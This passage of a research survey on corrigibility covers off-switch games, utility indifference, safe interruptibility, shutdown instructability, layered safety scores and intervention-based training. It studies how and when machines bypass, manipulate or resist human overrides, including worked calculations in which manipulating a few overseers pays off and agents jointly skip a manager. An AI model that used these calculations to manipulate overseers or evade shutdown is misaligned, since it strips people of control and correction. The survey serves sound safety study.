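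The loss, |μ|Pr(*C*), is how much corrections would reduce the expected payoff if they were made at random. The gain, σ²E[π′(*U*)], arises because her corrections depend on *U*. The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[*U*π(*U*)] = μE[π(*U*)] + σ²E[π′(*U*)]. If μ is positive, acting immediately is worth μ, and subtracting this from E[*U*π(*U*)] leaves σ²E[π′(*U*)] − μ(1 − E[π(*U*)]), where 1 − E[π(*U*)] is the probability that she presses the switch.

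With μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, the gain is about 0.56. She presses the switch 35% of the time, so the loss is 0.35 and Δ is about 0.21. With σ = 0.5, the gain shrinks to 0.05 while the loss is still 0.28, and the machine should act without asking:

| Δ when μ = 1 | Rational person | Fallible person (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain machine (σ = 2) | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Confident machine (σ = 0.5) | 0.004 | −0.23 |

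*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives the exact boundary for this kind of person. The machine should wait as long as |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). The uncertain machine in the table should defer to anyone with β up to 2, including a person who approves only 62% of the actions worth 1 to her. The confident machine should defer only if β is 0.125 or less. A person with a β of 0.125 would approve 99.97% of those actions.

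Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the bottom right of the table with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, while the toddler might press an off switch at any moment and could hardly recognise a fault in the car's driving. The researchers therefore think it would be irresponsible to show the child the switch. They add that the problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. The car does know better than a toddler, but σ and β are the machine's own estimates, so a car that underestimates an adult passenger has the same incentive to hide the switch from her.

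### Beyond the bell curve

Normal distributions and this error formula are convenient assumptions that real beliefs need not fit. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) reduce the machine's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is beneficial, its average benefit if it is, its average harm if it isn't, and the person's error rate in each case. The formula for when waiting beats acting immediately is then the same as for the four-payoff score with *c* = *d* = 0, where *a* is the average benefit and *b* is the average harm.

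Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible person as a rational one who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that a person who minimises her own utility is a strange model of human error. This is a fair objection about psychology, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because someone with only two options can err only by choosing the worse one.

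More seriously, the formula is less general than Wängberg and colleagues claim. It multiplies average stakes by average error rates, which is correct only if the person errs as often when the stakes are high as when they are low. The fallible person in the table errs more often when the stakes are low. Facing the uncertain machine, she rejects about 18% of beneficial actions and 74% of harmful ones, and the five-number formula puts Δ at about 0.04. The true value is 0.21, because most of the beneficial actions she rejects would have done her little good. A designer who only counts wrongful rejections can therefore badly underestimate what a reviewer contributes.

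### More doubt than the evidence warrants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers against making a machine as uncertain as possible, even though uncertainty makes it defer. In their example, a designer programs a machine for customers whose preferences she knows only roughly, and each customer then gives the machine a noisy indication of what they want. The machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what this evidence supports. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer but reduces the benefit to the customer.

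The table shows one way this happens. If σ should be 0.5 but the designer sets it to 2, a machine facing the fallible person calculates that waiting gains 0.21, when it actually loses 0.23. Having many possible actions can also cause a loss, because a machine with no information about what the person wants can't tell which action to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss was steeper when there were more actions to choose from. The opposite mistake, too little uncertainty, makes the machine difficult to correct.

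A machine's uncertainty may not last, even if it is well judged at first. In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. As the machine learns, σ shrinks, and the person must make fewer errors for the machine to gain by deferring to her. This is harmless if it has learned her preferences correctly, so the outcome depends on the quality of its model of her.

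### Following orders and serving preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, the machine learns about a person over time. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the machine either carries out the order or does something else. She knows how much weight she gives to each feature of an action, such as its speed or cost, but she sometimes orders the wrong one. The machine infers the weights from her orders. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is how much more she benefits, on average, than she would with a machine that follows every order.

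A machine that follows every order can't do better than the person who gives them. A machine with a correct model of that person does better on average, unless she is perfectly rational, in which case it obeys every order and does equally well. It does better by combining evidence across rounds. If a passenger has chosen the fastest route 50 times and then picks a slow one that has no advantages, she has probably pressed the wrong button.

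The machine can improve on a person's orders only by disobeying some of them, so there is a tradeoff between obedience and the advantage. In the long run, the machine follows an order only if it is the best one available. If the person is less rational, the machine can eventually gain more by disobeying her, but it takes longer to learn when to disobey because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants.

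Early mistakes are a concern because the machine has seen few orders. The paper recommends estimating the person's weights by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make her orders so far most probable. With a sensible limit on the size of the weights, the machine then follows her first order if any preferences would make that order best. The theoretically optimal machine might refuse it, because its prior beliefs can outweigh a single order. Under maximum likelihood, misjudging how erratic she is also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, because an error in β scales all the estimated weights equally.

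### When the machine's model is wrong

An error about which features matter is much more harmful. Suppose a passenger likes the coast road for its view, but her car's model covers only travel time and fuel. No weighting of time and fuel explains her orders, so the car treats them as mistakes and keeps taking the motorway. In the simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a machine that lacked relevant features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. A machine with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

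The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The machine obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. If the machine uses maximum likelihood, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, a machine using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and eventually did just as well when none were.

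*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programming error instead. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, covers games in which a machine serves preferences that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the machine can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky route's value and tells the machine which route to take. In one case in ten, the programmer has made a sign error, and the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

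A faulty machine always takes the risky route, because its expected payoff there is at least 2 whatever the person says. A working machine takes that route only when it is safe, so it can earn the person 1.5 on average. Her best possible average across all cases is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so she would be better off without the machine.

Adding an off switch partway along the risky route changes nothing if the machine decides for itself whether to comply. The machine is sure that continuing is worth more than the 0 it gets for shutting down, and it knows that people occasionally make mistakes, so it treats the order to shut down as a mistake, like the certain machine in the off-switch game. If the programmer instead hard-codes the machine to shut down when told, the person can order the safe route every time and stop any machine that takes the risky one. This earns her 0.9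 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The fix fails if there is a detour around the place where the switch works, because a faulty machine will take it. Carey also tries utility indifference, which compensates the machine for what it loses by shutting down, but finds that it works only if the detour carries a small penalty.

These examples don't contradict the theorems, which assume that the machine has correct beliefs. A defender could also reply that any safety measure fails if someone implements it badly. Carey answers that much less has to go right for a hard-coded switch, which depends on one small module that engineers can verify, than for deference through uncertainty, which depends on the machine's entire set of prior beliefs and its reward function. An off switch is also meant for cases in which the other safeguards have failed. He adds that a test for one kind of error, such as missing features,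 leaves the machine exposed to all the others.

Carey is right about the off switch, but his argument leaves a role for uncertainty. A machine with a hard-coded switch and no uncertainty would shut down when told to, but it would never ask a person to decide. Uncertainty gives it a reason to bring decisions to the person before she notices a problem.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

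All of these models assume that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a machine can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal chances, and only she knows which. The machine writes a program that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the machine knows which. It can run the program, drop it, or ask her. A program that isn't run is worth 0. These are the payoffs if it runs:

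| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (the program fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. A person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0 she faces −1 or +5, an average of 2, so she agrees. Each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

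The best plan is for the machine to run old-version programs without asking and to ask only about new-version ones. The person gives the same answers as before. Old-version programs now contribute (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and new-version ones contribute 5/4, for a total of 1.75. The improvement comes from cases where an old-version program runs on an old computer. If the machine had asked, she would have rejected a program worth 3 to her, which would be a wrongful rejection even though she reasoned perfectly from what she knew.

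The machine can fix this by telling her which version the program is for. She can then approve only the two good combinations, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is again an optimal policy if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, or if it has no relevant information that she lacks.

Partial remedies are less reliable, because giving the person more information can make the machine ask her less often. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the machine's program is of type A or type B. If the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to ask every time, which is worth 1. If she knows the full number, the best plan is for the machine to run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3.

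Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, a machine that can send a wider range of messages asks less often in optimal play, if the messages still can't convey everything it has observed. New information lets the pair carry out plans that were impossible before, and the best of these may involve more asking or less. Asking can itself be a signal. In the first example, a person who knows the machine's plan can infer from a question that the program is for the new version. But even if she ignores what the question implies, giving either side more information can change how often the machine asks in the same surprising ways.

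Garber and colleagues argue that she may still have reason to object to the best plan, even though it gives her the highest payoff, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. She might, for instance, be willing to give up a little efficiency to keep control over what runs on her computer, and the table doesn't include that preference. They also don't know how often such situations arise outside constructed examples. At the least, the file deletion game shows that a low rate of questions doesn't prove a machine has bad goals, and that telling the reviewer what the machine knows can help more than asking her more often.

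### The price of a question

As Garber and colleagues point out, the original results require that asking a question not lower the machine's utility. If it does, the machine should ask only when Δ is greater than the loss. For the confident machine facing a rational person, a loss of 0.005 is enough to make it act alone.

Benavoli and colleagues study a version where the person first tells the machine some of her preferences, and show how penalties on communication interact with the machine's uncertainty. In their example, she compares pairs of risottos with different amounts of butter, and the machine uses her answers to estimate how much she would like any given amount. It then cooks a new recipe, sticks with her usual one, or lets her choose. If she is fallible, it should let her choose only if it is still uncertain about her taste. If each message carries a penalty, a machine with no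 uncertainty never lets her choose, even if she is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her off switch shouldn't penalise communication with the machine.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Three statistical methods that track uncertainty sometimes deferred to the person. A method that keeps only its best estimate, which they liken to an ordinary neural network, never deferred. This result follows from the theory, since using a single estimate amounts to setting σ to 0, and it is little evidence of how any real network behaves. It still matters to designers because an uncertain system can act as though it were certain if nothing in its calculations represents the uncertainty.

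The main conclusion, that the machine defers to a fallible person only if it is uncertain, also holds when the person can't tell two similar recipes apart and so has no preference between them.

Repeated decisions create another problem. Suppose the machine has ten rounds left, and the person switches it off because it has proposed something worth −1 to her. If it could find an action worth 1, staying on would be worth up to 9 over the remaining rounds, while shutting down is worth 0. The machine then has a reason to ignore the switch for her own good. One remedy is to let her also answer "don't do that, but stay on". If she knows about the better action, she can choose this answer, so the machine can infer from being switched off that she expects nothing useful from the remaining rounds. Overman and Bayati have since extended the off-switch game to many steps in their Oversight Game.

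### Two machines and one manager

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether machines that would each defer when alone still defer when they work side by side. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the combined profit is 0.4*U*₁ + 0.6*U*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it ran alone and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager knows the true profits but can still make mistakes, with β = 1.

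Either agent would ask if the other campaign were cancelled. The boundary σ²/(2β) is 0.5, just above 0.48, and asking is worth 0.49 against 0.48 for launching. The table shows what each agent expects when both campaigns are possible, with the first agent's estimate given first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

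If agent 2 asks, agent 1 does slightly better by launching, because asking would let the manager run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. The only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager, since neither agent then gains by changing its own choice. By their own estimates, both would be better off if both asked.

The problem disappears if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's decision then has no effect on what the other contributes, so agents that defer alone also defer together, however many there are. Even a small departure from this condition can make an agent stop deferring. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, and the two actions together produce an extra 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, which is above the boundary of 0.5, so it no longer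 defers. Agrawal and colleagues report that such failures were common across many ways of combining the two values. However, their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate, and real agents that could coordinate might settle on deferring.

The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. A perfectly rational manager would always pick the most profitable option open to her. Asking her leaves more options open than launching does, so it would be at least as good as launching for both agents, whatever they believed about each other's campaigns.

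## Utility functions meant to remove the motive to resist an override

In the off-switch game, a machine defers only while it is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough. Some researchers have looked for utility functions that would make a machine accept an override regardless of what it believes about its task or the person. Their designs change the utility the machine gets when someone stops it, the utility it gets for asking, or which outcomes it compares.

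### Compensation for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a guard ready to detonate explosives to destroy it. This threat doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

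Suppose a machine earns 10 points if a person leaves it alone and 2 if she shuts it down. If the chance of shutdown is *q*, its expected score is 10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*. It would therefore give up as much as 8*q* points to prevent a shutdown, which is 2 points when *q* is 25%. If the designer adds 8 points after a shutdown, the expected score becomes 10(1 − *q*) + (2 + 8)*q* = 10, whatever *q* is, so the machine has no reason to make a shutdown less likely.

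Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed utility functions of this kind. In general, the compensation is

*f* = E[normal utility | no shutdown order] − E[shutdown utility | shutdown order]

The machine calculates both averages from its own beliefs, so the designer doesn't need to know what the task is worth. But the compensation has to be exact. If it were 7, the machine would expect 10 − *q* and still gain by blocking the switch. If it were 9, the machine would expect 10 + *q* and gain by provoking a shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose taking this preference for shutdown to its extreme by building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. The obvious objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the switch, but they argue that designers can overcome this.

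With exact compensation, the formula gives each rejected decision the average score of the approved ones, so neither wrongful nor rightful rejections lower the machine's score. If the reviewer never errs, every approved decision is correct, and a machine that is right 10% of the time scores as well as one that is right 90% of the time.

The machine also has no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch is about to fail and repairing it deducts 0.1 points, the machine expects 9.9 points with the repair and 10 without it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, specifies a machine that preserves its switch and tries neither to prevent nor to cause its use. The 8 points remove the motive to prevent or cause the switch's use, but they don't give the machine a reason to preserve it.

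Soares and colleagues also wanted the machine to pass its shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it creates. An indifferent machine can build a helper with no off switch, since it gains nothing by adding one. They concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements.

The machine may still detour around the switch if the compensation depends on the machine's expected reward once it has reached the place where the switch works. Carey suggests basing the compensation instead on what the machine would earn by avoiding shutdown altogether.

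### A robot that changes jobs

An override can also give a machine a new task instead of shutting it down. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Staff check the ID of 1% of attendees, and the robot loses 1 if they have to correct a wristband. It can also ask for ID itself, but it loses 1 each time.

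Half the attendees are old enough, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is old enough in two thirds of cases. The robot expects about 0.50 per person if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough. It gives them to everybody instead, because it then expects 0.99 per person, as the staff's corrections are too rare to matter.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar. This subtracts everything the robot expects to earn at the bar and adds the most it could still have earned under the door's scoring, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands. They prove that the robot acts optimally under the door's scoring before the move and under the bar's scoring afterwards. They also admit that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, and suggest that subtracting slightly less than the full bar earnings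 would make the correction more stable.

Their other, simpler solution is to score the robot only on people whose ID the staff check and give it 0 for everyone else. They prove that, as long as the robot can't influence who gets checked, it then behaves as though the staff will check everybody and catch every wrong wristband. The drawback is that a robot that has to learn from its score would learn from only one attendee in a hundred.

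### Interruptions that do not distort learning

A machine that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for a trip along a corridor and 8 for a trip across a yard. Staff stop it on 30% of its corridor trips, and it gets 0 for a stopped trip. If the robot averages its results, it rates the corridor at 7 and switches to the yard.

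Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 as *safe interruptibility*. The aim is for the robot to rate each route as if nobody interrupted it, so the corridor stays at 10. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), their technique yields variants of popular learning algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method, shows how this can work. It rates a step by the best action available next, even if the robot takes a different one. If an interruption just forces the robot's next action, the forced stop doesn't lower the corridor's rating.

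Neither a wrongful nor a rightful rejection affects what this robot learns. If staff stop it because it keeps nearly hitting patients, its estimate of the corridor's value stays at 10 unless the near misses also reduce its reward. Safe interruptibility therefore suits interruptions unrelated to the quality of the decision, such as when a cleaner needs the floor clear, but it poorly suits refusals that a reviewer intends the machine to learn from.

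### A machine that obeys and still manipulates

An off switch protects a person only if she uses it at the right times. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turn this into three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the machine, along with any helpers it has created, shuts down whenever she tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off stopping the machine than letting it continue.
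- *Caution*: the expected value of shutting down is at least 0, the neutral level. This stops the machine from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid that would fail without it.

A machine is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour leaves the human overseeing it vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a machine never has a negative expected value for her. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human gives the order to stop and an obedient machine follows it. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The machine is therefore worth at least as much to her as stopping every time would be, and caution ensures that stopping every time is worth at least 0.

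The guarantee does not limit wrongful rejections. A person who orders a shutdown every time counts as vigilant, and the machine then does no harm, but it also does no work.

Vigilance is the condition that indifference fails to ensure. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person is equally likely to want the machine on or off. If the machine doesn't manipulate her, she orders a shutdown exactly when she wants one. Manipulating her gets the machine a little extra reward and may keep her from ordering a shutdown even when she wants it off.

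The indifferent machine has no motive to avoid the order, but it manipulates her anyway for the extra reward. It then obeys every order it receives. When she wants it off but the manipulation keeps her silent, the result for her is −4. Her average over all cases is −¼, so a neutral outcome would have been better for her. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations could behave like this, with a record of perfect obedience, if flattery kept people talking and also made them less willing to leave.

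A large penalty for disobedience doesn't remove a machine's motive to prevent a shutdown order. Suppose a machine earns 10 if left alone and 2 if shut down, with no compensation for the difference, and loses 1,000 whenever it ignores an order. It will obey, because ignoring the order would leave it with −990. But it still earns 8 more if the human never gives the order, just as it would without the penalty.

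Carey and Everitt combine the punishment with compensation and prove that a large enough punishment then produces obedience to every order that actually comes. The size their proof requires is

*k* > 2ζ / Pr(she orders a shutdown and the machine continues)

where ζ is the largest expected task reward, positive or negative. If ζ is 10 and a plan disobeys in 1% of runs, *k* must exceed 2,000. The rarer the disobedience, the larger the punishment has to be. The proof also assumes that an indifferent machine leaves the person vigilant, which is the very thing that fails in their example. It assumes too that the machine can still shut down after its first action, however it has behaved. The punishment secures obedience to the orders she gives, but it doesn't make her give the right ones.

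*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes some of the other problems. The machine scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where the person orders a shutdown and one where she doesn't, and ignores its influence over which one comes about. It always counts the world with the order, so it now receives the full punishment there if the switch is broken, and a repair that lowers its score by 0.1 is well worth making. For the same reason, it avoids building helpers that won't stop. But Carey and Everitt show that it still manipulates the person in their example.

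Carey and Everitt offer their own method, which discards every plan that fails any of the three conditions and picks the remaining plan with the highest reward. Checking vigilance and caution directly requires the person's true utility function, and they acknowledge that a designer who had that function could just build a machine to maximise it. In practice, designers would need approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or penalising the machine for effects that are hard to reverse.

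### Putting deference above the task

A designer can also reward the act of asking so heavily that no task is worth a bypass. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), gives the machine five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a deduction for any change in whether the off switch is likely to work.
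3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a deduction for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task*: the ordinary value of the result.

The machine maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The table shows the scores for a correct action worth 1, assuming the machine is truthful and doesn't affect the switch or other goals.

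| What happens | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine asks and the person approves | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| The machine asks and the person wrongly refuses | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| The machine acts without asking | −10 | 6 | 1 | −3 |

The machine loses 1 point for a wrongful rejection and 20 for a bypass. The person's judgement doesn't affect whether the machine should ask, because asking scores 16 even if she refuses everything. Nayebi proves that for a single decision, the best policy is always to ask, whatever each side knows. In the file deletion game of Garber and colleagues, this machine would ask about every program. That leaves the person worse off than if it skipped some questions, unless it also tells her which version each program is for.

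The same rule makes the self-driving car wait for the toddler's permission. The score also doesn't count the reviewer's time, so the machine asks about trivial decisions as readily as dangerous ones.

Truthfulness gives less protection than its high priority suggests. In the example, the machine gains a point if the person approves, and it can pursue that point by choosing which true facts to mention. Nayebi replies that the low-impact score blocks misleading truths that lead to irreversible results, but it doesn't block those that lead to reversible results. His proof that the person benefits assumes vigilance and caution.

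A real machine would have to learn the five scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. For a single decision, Nayebi limits the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect that counts:

Pr(failure) ≤ *C*(ε₁ + 4ε₂)

Here ε₁ is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best one, ε₂ is the largest error in its total score, and *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, *C* is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is 16%. If both are 0.1, which is less than 1% of the 17 points for an approved action, the limit is 160%, so it guarantees nothing.

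Nayebi also states a theorem for machines that make a series of decisions, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the value to the machine of a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now, and let *M* be the largest total score in one step. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). The margin for side effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, while *M* is more than four times that weight, so γ has to be below 1/9, and below 0.009 with the weights in the example. A machine that discounts future rewards this heavily has little reason to protect them, so the theorem does not cover the machines most likely to resist an override.

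Nayebi called the scheme "implementable" in the first version of the paper (2025), but dropped that word in the 2026 version and wrote that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

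### Outcomes the machine does not rank

All the designs described so far assume that the machine can compare any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes dropping that assumption. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, calls this the leading proposal for corrigibility.

Thornley's machine has *incomplete preferences*. It ranks runs of the same length, so it prefers a long run worth 10 to a long run worth 9, but it has no preference between a long run and one that a shutdown cuts short. An indifferent machine would prefer whichever of the two runs had 0.01 added to it, so compensation for a shutdown would have to be exact. Thornley's machine would still have no preference after such a small addition, so the designer doesn't need to calculate any compensation.

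Suppose the machine can give up 1 point to disable its off switch. If it does, it gets a long run worth 9. If it doesn't, it gets a long run worth 10 or, if the person shuts it down, a short run worth 2. An ordinary machine would disable the switch if a shutdown were likely enough, because 9 is much better than 2. This machine doesn't rank a long run worth 9 against a short run worth 2, so the risk of shutdown gives it no reason to disable the switch. It can compare only the two long runs, and disabling the switch would leave it with 9 instead of 10.

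A machine with no reason to give up points to resist an override might still do so, so the design also needs a rule. The machine must reject any option that is worse for some length of run and better for none. After a wrongful rejection, it has 2 points and doesn't count this as a loss of 8. Unfortunately, the rule also prevents it from giving up 0.1 points to repair the switch, because the repair makes its long runs worse and no short run better.

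The main objection, from decision theory, is that a machine with gaps in its preferences might make a series of permissible swaps that leaves it with something it ranks below what it had at the start. For example, it might swap a long run worth 10 for a short run worth 2, since it ranks neither above the other, and then swap the short run for a long run worth 9 for the same reason.

The standard reply is that the machine can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the long run worth 10, it would refuse the one worth 9, so incomplete preferences need not lead to losses. But this rule makes the machine's behaviour depend on its past, which can interfere with shutdown. A machine that has passed up a shutdown worth 2 would refuse a later one worth 1, if complying were its own choice.

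### When every override counts as a loss

Clark argues that a machine can have a motive to weaken human control whatever its goal, including human welfare. Let *X* be how much of its goal the machine expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* the chance of an override, and *L* the average loss from an override. The machine expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *X* is 100, *v* is 10% and *L* is 50, it expects 95. Lowering *v* to 2% would raise this to 99.

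The argument applies only to a machine whose goal is *settled*, meaning that it expects that overrides won't teach it anything or save it from mistakes. Such a machine in effect treats every rejection as wrongful. A machine that expected its overseers to catch some of its errors might value their power to intervene, even if it were certain of its goal. Clark also assumes that the machine can rank all outcomes, so he accepts that his argument doesn't cover Thornley's design.

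A motive doesn't necessarily lead to action. Clark compares accepting the risk of an override with making oneself indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. For influence, leaving aside any loss from having less capable overseers, the gain over doing nothing is

*q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*)

where *q* is the chance of success, Δ the expected loss avoided, *c* the cost of trying, *p* the chance of provoking an override, *d*′ the loss if that happens, and *d* the original expected loss *vL*. Take *d* = 5, *q* = 0.5, Δ = 4, *c* = 0.5 and *d*′ = 50. If the chance of provoking an override is 10%, the attempt is worth −3 and the machine should leave its overseers alone. If the chance is 1%, the attempt is worth 1.05. The result depends heavily on how well the overseers can detect manipulation.

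A machine with the goal of human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but it might lose little by manipulating a few overseers. Clark supposes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, working in laboratories and regulatory bodies, have the power to intervene. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, and manipulation destroys at most all of its targets' welfare, manipulating all 20,000 reduces the total by at most 2.5 millionths. On the scale used above, that is a loss of at most 0.00025 points, against a gain of 1.05.

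This comparison also assumes that welfare is a sum over individuals and that manipulation harms only the people manipulated. It equates the most the machine could achieve with the population's total welfare, which Clark says he stipulates without evidence. A system with a small effect on welfare has much less to gain, so even a tiny cost might deter it. If 200 residents oversee a system that serves a town of 10,000, the cost rises to as much as 2% of total welfare.

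The answer also depends on what counts as welfare. If people are worse off whenever nobody can hold the system governing them accountable, then manipulating the overseers harms the whole population, and the goal does protect the override.

Settledness is the hardest condition to accept. A machine that places no value on correction is mistaken if its reviewers catch errors, and the clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues caught half of the wrong recommendations. But an overconfident machine could make that mistake. Clark doesn't claim that current systems have settled goals, and nobody has measured the quantities in his formula, so the argument gives the direction of the motive but not its strength.

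Overseers may also intervene less because the machine has earned their trust. Clark distinguishes this from manipulation by whether they can still intervene and still have an accurate view of what the machine is doing. A goal of welfare doesn't by itself give the machine a reason to prefer earning trust to manipulation, since both lower *v*. For the machine to prefer honesty, its goal would have to include people's informed control for its own sake.

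## Training experiments in which interventions and questions cost reward

The designs so far assume a machine that already has a utility function and can calculate with it. A robot that learns by trial and error starts with neither the function nor the ability to use it, and gradually does more of whatever earns reward. The simplest way to train it with human overrides is to give it a reward of −1 whenever a person intervenes and 0 otherwise.

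In the notation of the four-payoff score, this rule sets *a* and *b* to 0, *c* to 1 and *d* to −1. A wrong decision that nobody stops scores as well as a correct one, and the robot loses as much for a rightful rejection as for a wrongful one. A robot that could bypass its supervisor would never lower its score by doing so. The rule therefore suits only robots that cannot disable the stop button.

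### Learning from the stop button alone

Supervisors can often see that a robot is going wrong even if they couldn't write a reward function for its task. Other training methods require more of them. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot gets into. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes over the controls and the robot learns to copy the expert's actions. It learns nothing from when the expert chose to step in, so it may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them.

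RLIF, a method Luo and colleagues published in 2024, bases the reward entirely on that choice. It applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the −1 and 0 rewards, and favours variety where the rewards don't distinguish between actions. It works well if avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a case where RLIF fails. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. The researchers programmed a supervisor to stop the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these interventions by keeping the craft away from the ground instead of landing it.

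### Why avoiding interventions leaves the task open

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by *d*(*s*, *a*), the share of its time that it spends taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later steps counting for less. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the chance that the supervisor intervenes at that point, the policy's intervention rate is

*I*(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)φ(*s*, *a*)

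Suppose the lander can only land, hover or crash. Every policy is a mixture of the three, and the possible mixtures form a triangle with a pure behaviour at each corner. If the supervisor stops only crashes, any mixture of landing and hovering has an intervention rate of 0, and these mixtures make up one side of the triangle. In a realistic task, the policies form a many-sided solid instead of a triangle. The policies with the fewest interventions form a face of that solid, which can be a single corner or a large surface.

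*Intervention informativeness* is how narrowly the interventions pin down the behaviour that is wanted. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face:

max Σ [*d*(*s*, *a*) − *d*′(*s*, *a*)]*r*\*(*s*, *a*)

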